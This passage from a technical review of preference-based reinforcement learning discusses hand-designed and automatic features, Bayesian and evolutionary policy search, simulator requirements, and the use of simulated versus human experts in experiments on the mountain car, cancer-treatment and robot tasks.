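Researchers usually kept the number of comparisons small by having a person choose the features. Wirth and colleagues observe in their survey that most methods assume the features are given in advance, which shifts the work of choosing them to the user.

The bit count roughly measures how much that person contributes. Someone who cuts 1,000 possible features down to the 16 that matter saves the expert about 3,270 perfect comparisons. Someone who also knows the sign of each weight, for instance that a car should leave the road as rarely as possible, supplies one more bit per feature, or 16 of the remaining 50 bits.

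The designer may leave out a feature that matters. If no feature records how close a glass of water comes to a laptop, no number of comparisons will teach the robot to keep them apart. A short list of features also doesn't guarantee that a few comparisons will be enough. About 47 perfect comparisons would be enough for the chess program's 15 features, but it needed 2.12 million noisy ones for its best results.

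Wilson and colleagues used a trajectory distance in place of feature weights, but Wirth and colleagues note that defining a good distance takes a lot of knowledge of the task. Wilson's group chose Euclidean distance, which is hard to apply when states have many dimensions or aren't numerical. Choosing how to scale each dimension is also a form of feature design, even in a task as simple as the mountain car. In its standard form, position varies over a range of 1.8 and speed over a range of only 0.14, so speed would barely affect an unscaled distance, even though the car needs speed to get up the hill.

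### Clustering and kernels as alternatives

It would be wrong to say that people designed all the features by hand. Clustering and kernels both produced features automatically.

The clustering method comes from the 2011 algorithm of Akrour and colleagues, and it builds features without a description of walls or the goal's location. At every time step, the robot records its sensor readings and motor commands, which come to ten numbers for the robot in the maze. The robot adds the new situation to its list if the situation differs from every one already listed by more than 0.45 in at least one number. Each entry becomes a feature, and its value is the fraction of the run that the robot spent in similar situations. Older runs get a zero for each new entry.

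The expert still has to supply the threshold. The number of features grows exponentially with the precision and with the number of independent ways in which the readings can vary. With four such ways, halving the threshold multiplies the number of features by about 16, and with ten, by about 1,000. Akrour and colleagues call this growth the main limitation of their approach.

The features can also miss things an expert would see. The robot's infrared sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so they could not distinguish between places far from a wall. Features based on fractions of time omit the order of events, and in APRIL they also omit the length of the run. In APRIL's mountain car task, recording stopped when the car reached the top, so no feature represented success. Inverse reinforcement learning had more difficulty with this task than with cancer treatment, which Akrour and colleagues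 blamed on the lack of expert features.

Kernels take a different route. The 2016 algorithm of Wirth and colleagues picks a sample of the states and actions that the agent has already encountered and places a bump, called a radial basis function, on each one. For a sampled point cⱼ, the feature has the form

φⱼ(s) = exp(−‖s − cⱼ‖² / 2h²),

which is 1 at the sampled point and falls towards 0 as s moves away from it. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. The utility is still a weighted sum, but it can now rise and fall across the state space in almost any shape.

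The algorithm learned to balance a bicycle from about 26 comparisons, using 400 features. It learned to swing a pendulum upright from about 41 comparisons, using 700 features, and to control the acrobot, a pendulum with two joints, from about 16, using 300. For 700 features, the formula gives about 2,300 perfect comparisons, so 41 cannot have determined all the weights. The agent had far fewer than 700 things to learn, because neighbouring bumps overlap and one answer changes the utility across a whole region.

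Computing time was not the obstacle on these tasks, since the simpler of two fitting methods took less than 0.1 seconds and the Bayesian one took up to 150. But Wirth and colleagues conclude in their survey that kernel methods require heavy computation and scale poorly to spaces with many dimensions, and they doubt that the Gaussian process in Kupcsik's work, a related technique, would suit policies with many parameters. A regular grid with ten bumps along each dimension needs 100 bumps in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Placing bumps only where the agent has been avoids most of this growth, but leaves little basis for estimating the utility anywhere else.

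The method also needed more manual tuning than the word "automatic" suggests. Wirth and colleagues set the bandwidth and the number of bumps separately for each task, and they hand-tuned the spread of weights assumed at the outset and the steepness of the curve linking utilities to answers. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so testing a setting took only computing time. With a human expert, each test would have required more answers. The state descriptions were also compact, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. These work well for measuring similarity, whereas camera pixels generally don't.

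Clustering and kernels are therefore only a partial exception to the need for small, hand-designed feature spaces. With these methods, a few dozen comparisons could be enough for hundreds of features that no person had written down. But on the tasks where they worked, someone had already reduced each situation to a handful of meaningful numbers, and the expert would judge situations with similar numbers alike. Learning from few comparisons required a description of this kind, and the easiest way to get one on these tasks was to keep the problem small.

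Recent work still relies on a small space, but the algorithm now does more of the searching for it. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, start from the same limit of one bit per answer and note that earlier Bayesian methods for choosing questions used simple, low-dimensional models. Their reward model is a neural network. Before the questions start, they train it briefly on a small set of comparisons, record how its parameters change, and extract the few directions that account for most of the change. The algorithm then makes Bayesian updates only along those directions. On standard simulated control tasks, it needed no more comparisons than four other Bayesian methods for neural networks, and sometimes fewer.

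## Why the learned policies stayed small and depended on simulators

Asking the expert only a few well-chosen questions leaves more work for the agent. Between one answer and the next question, it typically updates its beliefs about the utility, searches for a better policy, generates candidate trajectories and chooses which one to show. In most of the methods, updating beliefs takes only computation, but the other steps require predicting how untried policies would behave. Methods usually did this by running a simulator, often thousands of times per question.

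### Updating beliefs about the utility

An agent that keeps a single best guess for the weights θ can refit it almost instantly. Several later methods kept a probability for every possible θ instead, so that the agent could tell how uncertain it was. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | answers) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ᵢ P(answerᵢ | θ).

The left-hand side is the posterior, P(θ) is the agent's belief before the first question, and P(answerᵢ | θ) comes from the response model. To predict a trajectory's utility, the agent must average over the posterior, and usually there is no exact formula for that average. Trying 100 values of each weight would take 10,000 evaluations for two weights and 10³² for 16.

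Markov chain Monte Carlo replaces this grid with a random walk. The agent starts at some θ, proposes a small random change and compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new points. It always moves if the new point is more probable. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the new point's posterior probability divided by the old point's. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its probability, so a plain average over the visited points approximates the average the agent needs.

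Successive points on the walk are nearly identical, so it has to be long. In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used five million steps to get 10,000 samples for a grid world with 25 states. With 25 weights and 60 answers, each step takes about 1,500 multiplications, or 7.5 billion for the whole walk. Instead of repeating the walk after every answer, they reweighted the old samples and ran a new walk only when the effective sample size fell below a fifth of the number of samples.

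The extra computation didn't always improve the results. In the 2016 algorithm of Wirth and colleagues, the sampler drew 200,000 points per update and took at least 800 times as long as a linear program that found a single set of weights. The version using the linear program did best in a grid world and about as well as the best sampled version on the bicycle task. On the pendulum task it improved fastest at first, but a sampled version overtook it.

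Using a posterior over policies, as Wilson and colleagues do, is more demanding because the agent has to compare each candidate policy's own trajectories with the ones the expert has seen. According to Akrour and colleagues, this takes many runs of each candidate. The survey by Wirth and colleagues states that the method needs no new trajectories for this comparison. They presumably mean no new runs of the real system, since the comparison still requires trajectories from each candidate.

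### Evolution strategies and the 100-parameter estimate

APRIL and its 2011 predecessor improved their policies through random changes, using an evolution strategy, which is a form of direct policy search. Each round creates λ altered copies of a parent policy, and the best of the parent and its copies becomes the next parent. The agent only needs to be able to run policies in the environment. But it learns only one number from each run, so a car that drives well for 900 steps and then makes a mistake can score the same as one that was mediocre throughout.

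Wirth and colleagues estimate in their survey that direct policy search typically suits policies with fewer than 100 parameters. They don't derive the figure, but a rough calculation shows why there is a limit. Even on a smooth, bowl-shaped landscape, the simplest evolution strategy needs about 3.4 tries per parameter to halve its distance from the best policy, or about 340 tries for 100 parameters. A robot whose runs last 20 seconds would need almost two hours for one halving, and the expert's next answer may change which policy is best.

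APRIL's network for cancer treatment had 397 parameters, four times the survey's limit. By the same calculation, one halving would take about 1,350 tries. Akrour and colleagues averaged each candidate's score over 11 simulated treatments and fitted two support vector machines for each treatment, so these tries would require about 15,000 simulated treatments and 30,000 fits. That much computation is feasible when a simulated treatment takes only 12 steps of a short program.

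The task was also easier than the parameter count suggests. The network had two inputs (tumour size and toxicity), 99 hidden neurons and one output, the dose. Each hidden neuron had four parameters and the output had one more, which makes 397. But the network only had to turn two numbers into a dose, and a great many settings of the parameters give nearly the same rule for doing so. The mountain-car network had the same design with nine hidden neurons, so it had 37 parameters. On both tasks, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, although one network was more than ten times as large as the other.

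The difficulty of learning a policy depends more on how many quantities the policy must respond to, how long a run lasts, and how rare good policies are than on the number of parameters or possible policies. For example, the 2013 work also included a small robot with 16 states and five actions, which allow about 150 billion policies. Given a table of transition probabilities, a standard algorithm still found the best policy for any given utility in negligible time.

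Akrour and colleagues also tested CMA-ES, a more sophisticated evolution strategy that adapts the size and direction of its random changes. It didn't catch up with APRIL on either task within the number of demonstrations they tried. By default, CMA-ES tries 14 candidates per generation for 37 parameters and 21 for 397, so if the expert has to see every candidate, 15 demonstrations cover only about one generation. An evolution strategy was practical here only if a learned utility scored most of the candidates and a simulator ran them.

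### Choosing a question can mean solving many control problems

Split by the expert's two possible answers, APRIL's expected utility of selection for a new trajectory τ, compared with the best one so far, τ*, is

EUS(τ) = P(τ ≻ τ*) · E[U(τ) | τ ≻ τ*] + P(τ* ≻ τ) · E[U(τ*) | τ* ≻ τ].

Suppose τ* has a utility of 0.5. Trajectory A has a known utility of 0.6, while B is equally likely to have a utility of 1.0 or 0.1. B's average utility is lower than A's, at 0.55, but the expert will keep τ* if B's utility turns out to be 0.1. B's EUS is therefore 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, against 0.6 for A, so the agent shows B.

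A more ambitious criterion, expected posterior utility, asks how good the best trajectory of all would be once the agent had the answer:

EPU(τ) = P(τ ≻ τ*) · max E[U(τ′) | τ ≻ τ*] + P(τ* ≻ τ) · max E[U(τ′) | τ* ≻ τ],

where each maximum is over all trajectories τ′. Evaluating one pair therefore requires solving two control problems. Viappiani and Boutilier had shown in 2010 that, if the expert makes no errors, the best pair according to EUS is also the best according to EPU. Akrour and colleagues extended the result to an expert who can err when two utilities differ by less than M. The loss from using EUS is then at most about M/19.6, or 0.025 for the value of M in their robot experiment. These guarantees apply when the agent is free to choose both trajectories. Always using τ* as one of them gives up some of that optimality, but the agent then has to search for only one policy.

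The search is still expensive, because the agent can't pick a trajectory directly. It has to find a policy that produces trajectories with a high EUS, and ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise EUS because it isn't a sum of rewards. The 2013 method breaks the search into problems that reinforcement learning can solve:

1. Draw a θ from the posterior.
2. Find the best policy for that θ by reinforcement learning.
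3. Work out the policy's average trajectory.
4. Average the values of θ for which this trajectory beats τ*, weighted by their probability, and return to step 2 with the result.

The average trajectory's EUS never falls from one round to the next, but the process can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Akrour and colleagues therefore started it from 50 different draws, so each question required solving at least 50 reinforcement learning problems. This took almost no time with 16 states, but if each problem took an hour, the expert would wait more than two days for the next question.

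A less computationally demanding option is to choose among trajectories the agent has already produced. Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), compared four criteria for choosing them. The choice of criterion made little difference on the bicycle and acrobot tasks. In the grid world, EUS was one of the two best criteria, although some of its runs struggled to converge. On the pendulum, it was slower to get past a plateau than a criterion based on how much the answer would change the posterior. Wirth concluded that well-controlled random exploration may make complex directed searches unnecessary. The results are good evidence for this in small tasks, where random variation often produces trajectories worth comparing.

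### Models, resets and starting states

Six of the 16 algorithms in the survey needed to know their environment's transition probabilities. In chess or Othello, the rules give the result of every move, but nobody can write down accurate probabilities for folding a shirt or walking over loose gravel. An approximate model may not be enough either. Wirth and colleagues warn that a planner can exploit small errors in the model and produce a plan that fails on the real system.

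Two more algorithms, by Fürnkranz and colleagues and by Wilson and colleagues, required the ability to start the system in any state. Fürnkranz's algorithm tries every action from the same state and follows each one to the end of the run, several times over. With four possible doses and ten repeats, a doctor would have to treat the same patient 40 times, starting from the same month each time. Similarly, nobody can return a real bicycle that is already falling over to exactly the same angle and speed. Wilson's method also requires someone to say which starting states are worth examining, which Akrour and colleagues think demands considerable expertise.

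*Programming by Feedback* could optimise policies without new runs by using transitions recorded in advance. This would suit a factory machine with years of logs. It would not work for tasks where nobody has yet reached the important states. For example, recordings of a pendulum swinging near the bottom contain no transitions from the top, where it has to be balanced.

Compared trajectories also had to begin in the same state, a requirement that was hard to meet outside a simulator. The expert in the 2013 robot experiment had to put the robot back in its initial position after every run. A hospital can't reset patients whose tumours were different sizes at diagnosis, and a household robot rarely finds two kitchens in the same condition. Wirth and colleagues suggest adding an artificial starting state that leads at random to the real ones, which satisfies the mathematical definition but doesn't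 make the comparisons fairer.

The bottle handover was an exception and did not need a simulator. Its utility was a function of the policy's parameters, so the agent could score a new policy without running it. The agent used runs of the real robot only to learn the utility function.

### An algorithm without a model

In 2016, Wirth and colleagues set out to remove most of these requirements. Their algorithm uses no transition probabilities, no resets to arbitrary states and no data collected in advance. Each round has four steps:

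1. The agent refits the utility to all the answers.
2. It scores the transitions it has recorded with the new utility and estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s.
3. It makes actions with higher values more likely.
4. It runs the new policy ten times and has the expert compare the most promising trajectory with the best one so far.

The second step saves many runs. An answer from the expert can change how good a transition is, but not what happened in it, so the agent can use old data again. The third step follows the rule

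π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η),

where V(s) is a baseline for the state and η controls the size of the change. The algorithm sets η so that the new policy stays within a fixed distance of the old one. The policy therefore remains partly random for longer, which supplies varied trajectories without a separate search for informative ones. The policy itself is a Gaussian process, a model that has no fixed number of parameters, so the 100-parameter estimate doesn't apply to it.

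At ten runs per round, the algorithm used 250 runs of 50 steps for the bicycle, 400 runs of 60 steps for the pendulum, and 150 runs of up to 500 steps for the acrobot. It outperformed *Programming by Feedback* in the grid world. On the acrobot, its median return after 15 rounds was −211, compared with −385 for an earlier algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz under the same conditions. On the pendulum, all versions struggled to exceed a return of about −1,900.

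For the acrobot task, Wirth and colleagues made sure that every experiment produced a usable preference within the first three rounds. A random policy seldom reaches the goal within 500 steps, and the simulated expert has no basis for preferring one failed run to another. Without that guarantee, a person might have had to watch many indistinguishable failures before seeing a pair they could rank.

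Although the method was model-free, all four test tasks were simulated. The algorithm still assumed a common starting state, which on a real bicycle would have meant setting it upright for each of the 250 runs. Computing time also remained a problem, mainly because of the Gaussian process. In the version in Wirth's thesis, a round took between 1 and 30 minutes, so 40 rounds could take up to 20 hours.

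### Which limits came from preferences

Much of this difficulty came from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the use of preferences. An agent with a perfect numerical reward would also have needed thousands of runs to tune a large network by evolution, and would have used a simulator for the same reason. Inverse reinforcement learning also solves a reinforcement learning problem in every iteration. Wirth compared preference-based learning with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that reducing the feedback to binary answers was not a substantial problem. Working out which actions deserved credit mattered more, and ordinary reinforcement learning faces a version of that problem too.

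By 2015, deep networks were learning to play video games from numerical rewards, and in their survey Wirth and colleagues recommended using those methods for policies that work directly from sensor data. General limits on reinforcement learning therefore explain the small policies of 2011 better than those of 2016.

In preference-based learning, each new answer from the expert can change the utility and so reverse the ranking of two policies. Wirth dealt with this by re-evaluating all earlier policies after each update and continuing from the best. With a moderate limit on policy change, the agent went back an average of 3.4 rounds in the grid world and 0.6 on the pendulum.

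Searching for a good question also added time, and faster computers have not eliminated the delay. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a talk on this line of research, Akrour (2024) still described solving a reinforcement learning problem between questions as challenging with deep networks, which can take hours to days to train.

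## Experiments with simulated experts

A simulator shows the agent what a policy would do, but a person or another program still has to judge the result. In most published tests, a program did this. Three papers from 2012 illustrate the main designs. The program can compare the returns of two runs, apply a rule to their outcomes, or check which run more closely resembles the behavior of a hidden target policy. These designs can rank the same pair of runs differently, so a result obtained with one may not hold for the others.

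### Comparing returns

Fürnkranz and colleagues needed to know which of two actions is better in a given state. Their program finds out in four steps:

1. It takes the first action, follows the agent's current policy to the end of the run and adds up the rewards.
2. It repeats this up to a set number of times, between 10 and 200, and averages the returns.
3. It does the same for the second action.
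4. It records a preference only if a t-test finds a significant difference between the two averages.

Suppose the mountain car stands still on the valley floor, and the program makes ten runs for each action. On average, the car needs 92 steps to get out if it first accelerates forwards, 82 if it first coasts and 80 if it first accelerates backwards. With a penalty of 1 per step, the average returns are −92, −82 and −80. If the individual returns have a standard deviation of 10, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 9.4 between two averages. The program therefore records a preference for coasting and for accelerating backwards over accelerating forwards, but none between those two.

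An older method, approximate policy iteration, learns only from states with one clearly best action, so it would have discarded this state. The preference-based agent keeps the two preferences. When the mountain car had nine possible actions, the older method could use 15% of the sampled states and the preference-based one could use 54%. On a pendulum task, the figures were 27% and 78%. With many actions, the preference-based agent also found a good policy more often.

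This is good evidence that pairwise comparisons make better use of simulated runs, but it is weak evidence about learning without a reward, because the program calculates every preference from a numerical reward. Fürnkranz and colleagues kept these rewards because they needed them to compare their method with the older one.

Their cancer experiment uses no numerical reward. For each pair of doses, the program simulates ten pairs of treatments and picks a winner in each pair if it can. The rule is much the same as that of Busa-Fekete and colleagues. Survival comes first, and between two survivors the winner must be at least as good on both the highest toxicity and the final tumour size. A sign test then determines whether one dose has won often enough. If all ten pairs have a winner, one dose must win at least eight to pass a one-sided test at the paper's 10% level.

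On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate than four constant doses and a random choice of dose. Randomly mixing the constant doses couldn't match it on both toxicity and tumour size. These baselines were weak because none of them adjusted the dose to the patient's condition. The expert had no single score, so there was no best possible score to compare the policy with.

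A person could in principle have made these comparisons, which don't require assigning numbers. But four doses form six pairs, and comparing each pair ten times takes 60 comparisons per state. Even with only one state from each of the 1,000 training patients, each round of learning would require 60,000 comparisons.

### Applying an outcome rule

On the mountain car task, the simulated expert in APRIL prefers the run that reaches the top sooner or, if neither does, the one that came closest to it at any point. The expert has no rewards to add up.

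Suppose that in the best trajectory so far, the car climbed 90% of the way up at step 300 and then slid back for good. A new trajectory in which the car rocks between the slopes for a long time and reaches the top at step 640 ranks higher. A third that reaches the top at step 639 ranks higher still, although a person watching the last two runs would hardly notice the difference. Unlike the return, the rule can also rank two runs in which the car never reaches the top.

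For cancer treatment, the rule adds the tumour size and toxicity at the end of twelve months, and the simulated expert prefers the treatment with the lower total. If one patient ends with a tumour size of 0.3 and a toxicity of 1.2, and another with 0.5 and 0.9, the totals are 1.5 and 1.4, so the expert prefers the second treatment. If toxicity was highest at the end in both cases, the simulated expert used by Fürnkranz and colleagues would have given no preference, because each treatment is better on one measure.

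Adding the two measures also simplifies the task. While a tumour remains in the simulation, a higher dose shrinks it each month by exactly as much as it raises toxicity, so the dose has no immediate effect on the total. The total rises every month through tumour growth and the side effects of the disease. It can fall only after the tumour has gone, when a low dose lets toxicity decline. A good policy under this rule therefore has to remove the tumour and then cut the dose.

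Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks and averaged the results over 101 runs.

| Task | Measure of success | Inverse reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy | APRIL catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Steps to reach the top | After 7 iterations on average | After 15 iterations |
| Cancer treatment | Final tumour size plus toxicity | In the 2nd iteration | After 15 iterations |

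Inverse reinforcement learning needs a complete expert trajectory at the start and nothing more from the expert, while APRIL starts with no demonstration and needs one yes-or-no answer per iteration. About 15 of these answers were therefore as useful as one expert demonstration, which is impressive if they came from someone who couldn't have given the demonstration.

The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to inverse reinforcement learning, which was run without its usual expert-chosen features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 15 answers would match inverse reinforcement learning at its best.

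### Comparing behaviour with a hidden target policy

Wilson and colleagues gave their expert a hand-designed policy that performs almost optimally. The agent never sees this target policy. For each query it shows the expert two short clips, A and B, that begin in the same state, and the expert answers as follows:

1. It works out what the target policy would have done from that starting state.
2. At each step, it measures how far the state and action in clip A are from those of the target policy, and adds up the distances. The total, averaged over the target policy's random variation, is d(A).
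3. It calculates d(B) in the same way.
4. It prefers A with probability Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. Wilson and colleagues set σ to 1.

Suppose the target policy would accelerate backwards at every step of two ten-step clips from the valley floor. The car accelerates backwards in eight steps of clip A and seven of clip B, and forwards in the rest. If the actions are coded as −1 and 1, each mismatch adds 2 to the distance, so d(A) is about 4 and d(B) about 6. The expert prefers A with probability Φ(2), or 98%.

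The positions and speeds barely affect the distance here. Under the standard mountain car equations, they add less than 0.5 even between two clips with opposite actions throughout, while the actions add 20. The simulated expert in effect counts matching actions. If both clips have eight matches in a different order, its answer is close to random. A person would find the comparison much harder, because the car moves less than 4% of the track's length in ten steps and the actions aren't visible.

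Wilson and colleagues compared three ways of choosing queries. The random strategy draws two policies from the agent's initial beliefs and ignores all previous answers. *Query by disagreement* draws two policies from the agent's current beliefs and looks for a starting state from which they behave differently. *Expected belief change* generates a set of candidate queries and picks the one whose answer should change the agent's beliefs most. It takes about ten times as long to compute as query by disagreement.

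| Task | Policy parameters | Steps per clip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 12 | 10 | 25 random queries identify the target |
| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | 50 selected queries match more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-pole | 12 | 10 or 20 | Selected queries learn much faster than random ones |
| Bicycle | 100 | 300 | Selected queries do about as well as random ones |

The agent learned the target policy on all four tasks, even with random queries. On the mountain car, the 50 queries were chosen by expected belief change. The gap between this strategy and random selection arose because many different policies produce nearly the same behaviour, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart and later pairs tended to repeat earlier ones. Some of the tenfold saving probably comes from using earlier answers in any way to choose queries, which the random strategy doesn't do.

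In the bicycle task, most starting positions lead to a fall whatever the rider does. Wilson and colleagues therefore started the clips close to balance, where good policies are easy to recognise and not rare. This explains how an agent can succeed with far fewer answers than the roughly 330 needed to locate a direction among 100 parameters.

The paper's text describes the learning curves as averages over 20 runs, but the figure caption gives 50. The text and caption also differ on the length of the cart-pole clips (10 or 20 steps). With 20 runs, the uncertainty in each average would be about 1.6 times as large as with 50. That is unlikely to overturn a tenfold difference, but it matters for the small differences on the acrobot and bicycle.

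### Who ranked the robots in 2011

Akrour and colleagues ran all the reported experiments on their 2011 algorithm in Roborobo, a public robot simulator, and used fixed rules to supply the preferences. Readers could easily think the algorithm learned from a person, because they present it as a way to train robots without a simulator and refer to the expert as "her".

For the task with two robots, the paper says that the preferences are "emulated". For the maze, it gives a fixed rule that counts a difference of less than 50 distance units or 50 time steps as a tie. The number of judgements also suggests that a program made them. The results are averages over 41 runs, and one comparison method needed 140 demonstrations per run to get the robot to the goal, so a person would have had to judge about 5,700 demonstrations for that method alone.

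In the maze, a robot has 2,000 time steps to reach a green zone, which takes about 1,000 steps on a good route. The preference-based agent reached it after 39 demonstrations on average. A method that used the same kind of evolutionary search, but had no learned utility to filter out unpromising policies, needed 140.

In the second task, two robots with the same policy explore an arena from random starting positions. The expert divides the arena into square tiles and counts the tiles that either robot visits while the two are less than 100 distance units apart. It therefore prefers a run in which the robots visit 60 tiles, all while close together, to one in which they visit 200 tiles but are close together for only 30. Most policies let the robots wander apart, so high scores are rare. The learned utility reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 10 compared with the method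 without one.

This second task is closer than the mountain car to the robot swarms that motivated the research, but the expert's precision is less realistic. A person could probably tell a well-coordinated pair of robots from two that never meet, but couldn't reliably tell 60 shared tiles from 55. The factor of 10 therefore applies to an expert who can count tiles.

### Why researchers simulated the expert

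Akrour and colleagues said they simulated APRIL's expert for reproducibility. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* points out that studies with people are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, because participants get tired and learn as they go. For example, someone who has watched 100 attempts at the mountain car task will probably judge the next one differently from the first.

Speed also matters, because researchers need to repeat each experiment dozens of times. Learning depends heavily on chance. An agent may happen to show the expert a good trajectory early on, so one run is weak evidence of how well an algorithm works. In *B-Pref*, a later benchmark for preference-based learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) call the use of real people "prohibitive" for this reason.

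A simulated expert also lets researchers measure success exactly. Lee and colleagues divide the average return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. Researchers cannot calculate this ratio when a person supplies the preferences, because they do not know the person's reward function. In that case, if the agent does badly, the cause could be the algorithm, inconsistent answers or a misunderstanding about the task.

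Finally, the experimenter can control the expert's flaws separately, whereas in people they change together. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts with a simulated adviser that gives optimal advice for the mountain car, then reduces its accuracy, availability or knowledge by set amounts. Other experiments varied how often an expert gave wrong answers.

These are strong reasons to start with a simulated expert. If an algorithm can't learn the mountain car task from a program that answers consistently, asking a person is unlikely to help. Simulation is also the right way to compare two methods of choosing questions, since both can query the same expert.

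### An expert that follows the learner's assumptions

Success with a simulated expert is harder to interpret, especially in the experiments of Wilson and colleagues. Their agent considers many candidate policies θ. After a query in which the expert prefers A to B, it multiplies the probability of each candidate by

Φ((d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / σ),

where d(A, θ) is the distance between clip A and what candidate θ would have done. This is the formula that generated the answer, with the candidate in place of the target policy. The agent and the expert use the same measure of distance and the same shape of noise, and the paper gives only one noise level. The agent even uses that level to choose its questions. Query by disagreement looks for pairs of clips whose distance is at least 1.64σ, the point at which Φ reaches 95%.

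The agent knows everything except the target policy, so given enough informative answers, Bayes' rule should lead it to a policy that behaves like the target. The experiment still tests whether the agent's approximate sampler can search a space of up to 100 parameters, and it measures how many answers the agent needs. But it can't show whether people answer according to this formula.

In the valley-floor query, the simulated expert prefers clip A, which has more backward acceleration, because the target policy would accelerate backwards. A person who looks for progress up the hill may prefer clip B, in which the car has moved slightly further forwards. The agent would take this answer as evidence that the target policy accelerates forwards on the valley floor, but a car that always does so gets stuck. More answers of the same kind would make the agent more certain of this mistake, because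 the formula treats errors as random and independent.

Such a mismatch could do more harm when queries are selected than when they are random, since the agent selects them using its own model. The result of 50 queries against more than 500 therefore holds for an expert who fits the model. It is unknown how much of the advantage would remain with an expert who doesn't, and Wilson and colleagues could have explored this with little extra work by giving the agent an expert that judged outcomes.

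APRIL's control experiments are less vulnerable to this objection. Its agent assumes that the expert's utility is a weighted sum of the time spent in different situations, whereas the mountain-car expert judges by the arrival time or the closest approach to the top. No weighted sum of those features reproduces this rule exactly, but the agent still learned a good policy. The 2011 maze and two-robot experiments have a similar mismatch. APRIL's artificial ranking test doesn't, because the true utility there was itself a weighted sum. The results with a mismatch are better evidence that a method can cope with an expert who doesn't share its assumptions, although these experts still applied one fixed rule without error.

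Later research on interactive learning found that the choice of expert affects results. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends simulated experts for saving time early in a project, but cites studies in which their results differed from those with human users. Replacing one simulated user with another can also make a large difference. *Interactive Visual Gym*, a November 2026 benchmark for assistants that interact with users in visual environments, tested one assistant on the same 90 episodes with four different language models playing the user. The assistant succeeded within the time limit in 2.2% to 28.9% of episodes, depending on the model. Those simulated users do much more than compare two clips, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to the mountain car, but the gap is a good reason to test an algorithm with more than one kind of simulated expert.

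### Tasks with a known goal

A simulated expert can answer preference queries only if someone has written down what makes one behaviour better than another. Preference-based learning is most useful for tasks where nobody can do that, so simulated experts can't directly test the method on those tasks.

An agent that can discover a goal without seeing the simulated expert's rule should also be able to discover a goal that nobody has written down, provided the two tasks are alike in every other way. They may not be, because a known goal can help in ways that have nothing to do with the expert's answers.

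The first problem is that the environment itself may reveal the goal. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Atari games, where a player who makes the wrong moves often gets stuck or dies. Agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well in these games without any reward. Another example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose runs end when it falls. An agent that received the same reward at every step, whatever it did, reached about a third of expert performance, because most of the task is staying upright.

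In 2011, Akrour and colleagues ran experiments on two robot tasks and a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent has to travel from one corner to the opposite one and stay there. On the grid, an agent that only looked for new behaviour, without using the expert's preferences, found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations. The preference-based agent needed about 30, but it found about 25 optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, compared with two for the novelty-seeking agent. In the maze, the novelty-seeking agent did badly, so the expert's preferences clearly contributed there. APRIL's control experiments had no baseline that ignored the expert, which makes it harder to tell how much the expert's 15 answers contributed.

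Experimenters can also use their knowledge of the goal when they design an experiment. On the pendulum and mountain car, Fürnkranz and colleagues used the true reward to decide when to stop training, which they did once the policy was good enough or its performance fell. Without a reward, someone would have had to judge when to stop. Similarly, Wilson and colleagues chose the starting positions for the clips knowing what balancing a bicycle involves. Such choices are reasonable, but they supply knowledge that isn't counted in the number of queries.

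*BEDD*, a 2023 dataset of demonstrations and human evaluations, makes the related criticism that researchers usually test methods for learning from human feedback on standard benchmarks, most of which don't need human feedback to identify the task. The BASALT competition instead used four tasks in the video game Minecraft that have no reward function. One is to build a house in the style of a village without damaging the village. People watch videos of two agents and say which did better, and a rating system turns their answers into scores.

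The organisers accepted that the evaluation could not be replicated exactly, because different people may judge the same videos differently, but they expected a repeat to give similar results. They considered human judges necessary because the tasks were chosen for their lack of a formal description of success, which any automatic score would probably have required.

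## Experiments with human judgements, 2010 to 2017

Only a few experiments before the end of 2017 used people instead of a simulated expert. In some, a person answered the agent's queries as it learned. Others, such as the chess project, used judgements that people had already recorded. A live judge can answer whichever query would help the agent most, but someone has to find the judge and run the robot. Recorded judgements can be far more numerous, but the agent is limited to what they cover.

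### The authors as experts

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. They were interested in swarms, where robots dock to form a larger machine. Two papers, *Interactive Robot Education* and *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, describe the experiment.

The researchers greatly simplified the task before consulting the expert. The robot's camera took four pictures a second, each 52 × 39 pixels, and a hand-written rule assigned each picture to one of 16 states: 15 combinations of five distances and three directions to the target, plus one for "nothing in sight". The robot had five actions: stay still, move forwards, move backwards, turn left and turn right. The researchers also supplied the transition probabilities, so the robot didn't have to learn how its actions changed its state. The expert's answers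 were needed only to determine 16 weights, one for the time spent in each state.

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The robot ran a policy for 80 time steps, which is about 20 seconds if a step lasts one camera frame.
2. The expert compared this run with the best earlier one, from memory.
3. The expert triggered the robot's front sensors to answer "better" or its back sensors to answer "worse". Akrour and colleagues also describe a third answer, given through the side sensors, for a run that was neither better nor worse.
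4. The expert put the robot back in its starting position.

The authors themselves served as the experts. They repeated the training five times, and each time the robot had a policy that reached the target after five answers. This is fast but not surprising, since singling out one goal among 16 states takes at least log₂ 16 = 4 perfect answers, and the authors call the task easy because the robot can reach the target without losing sight of it.

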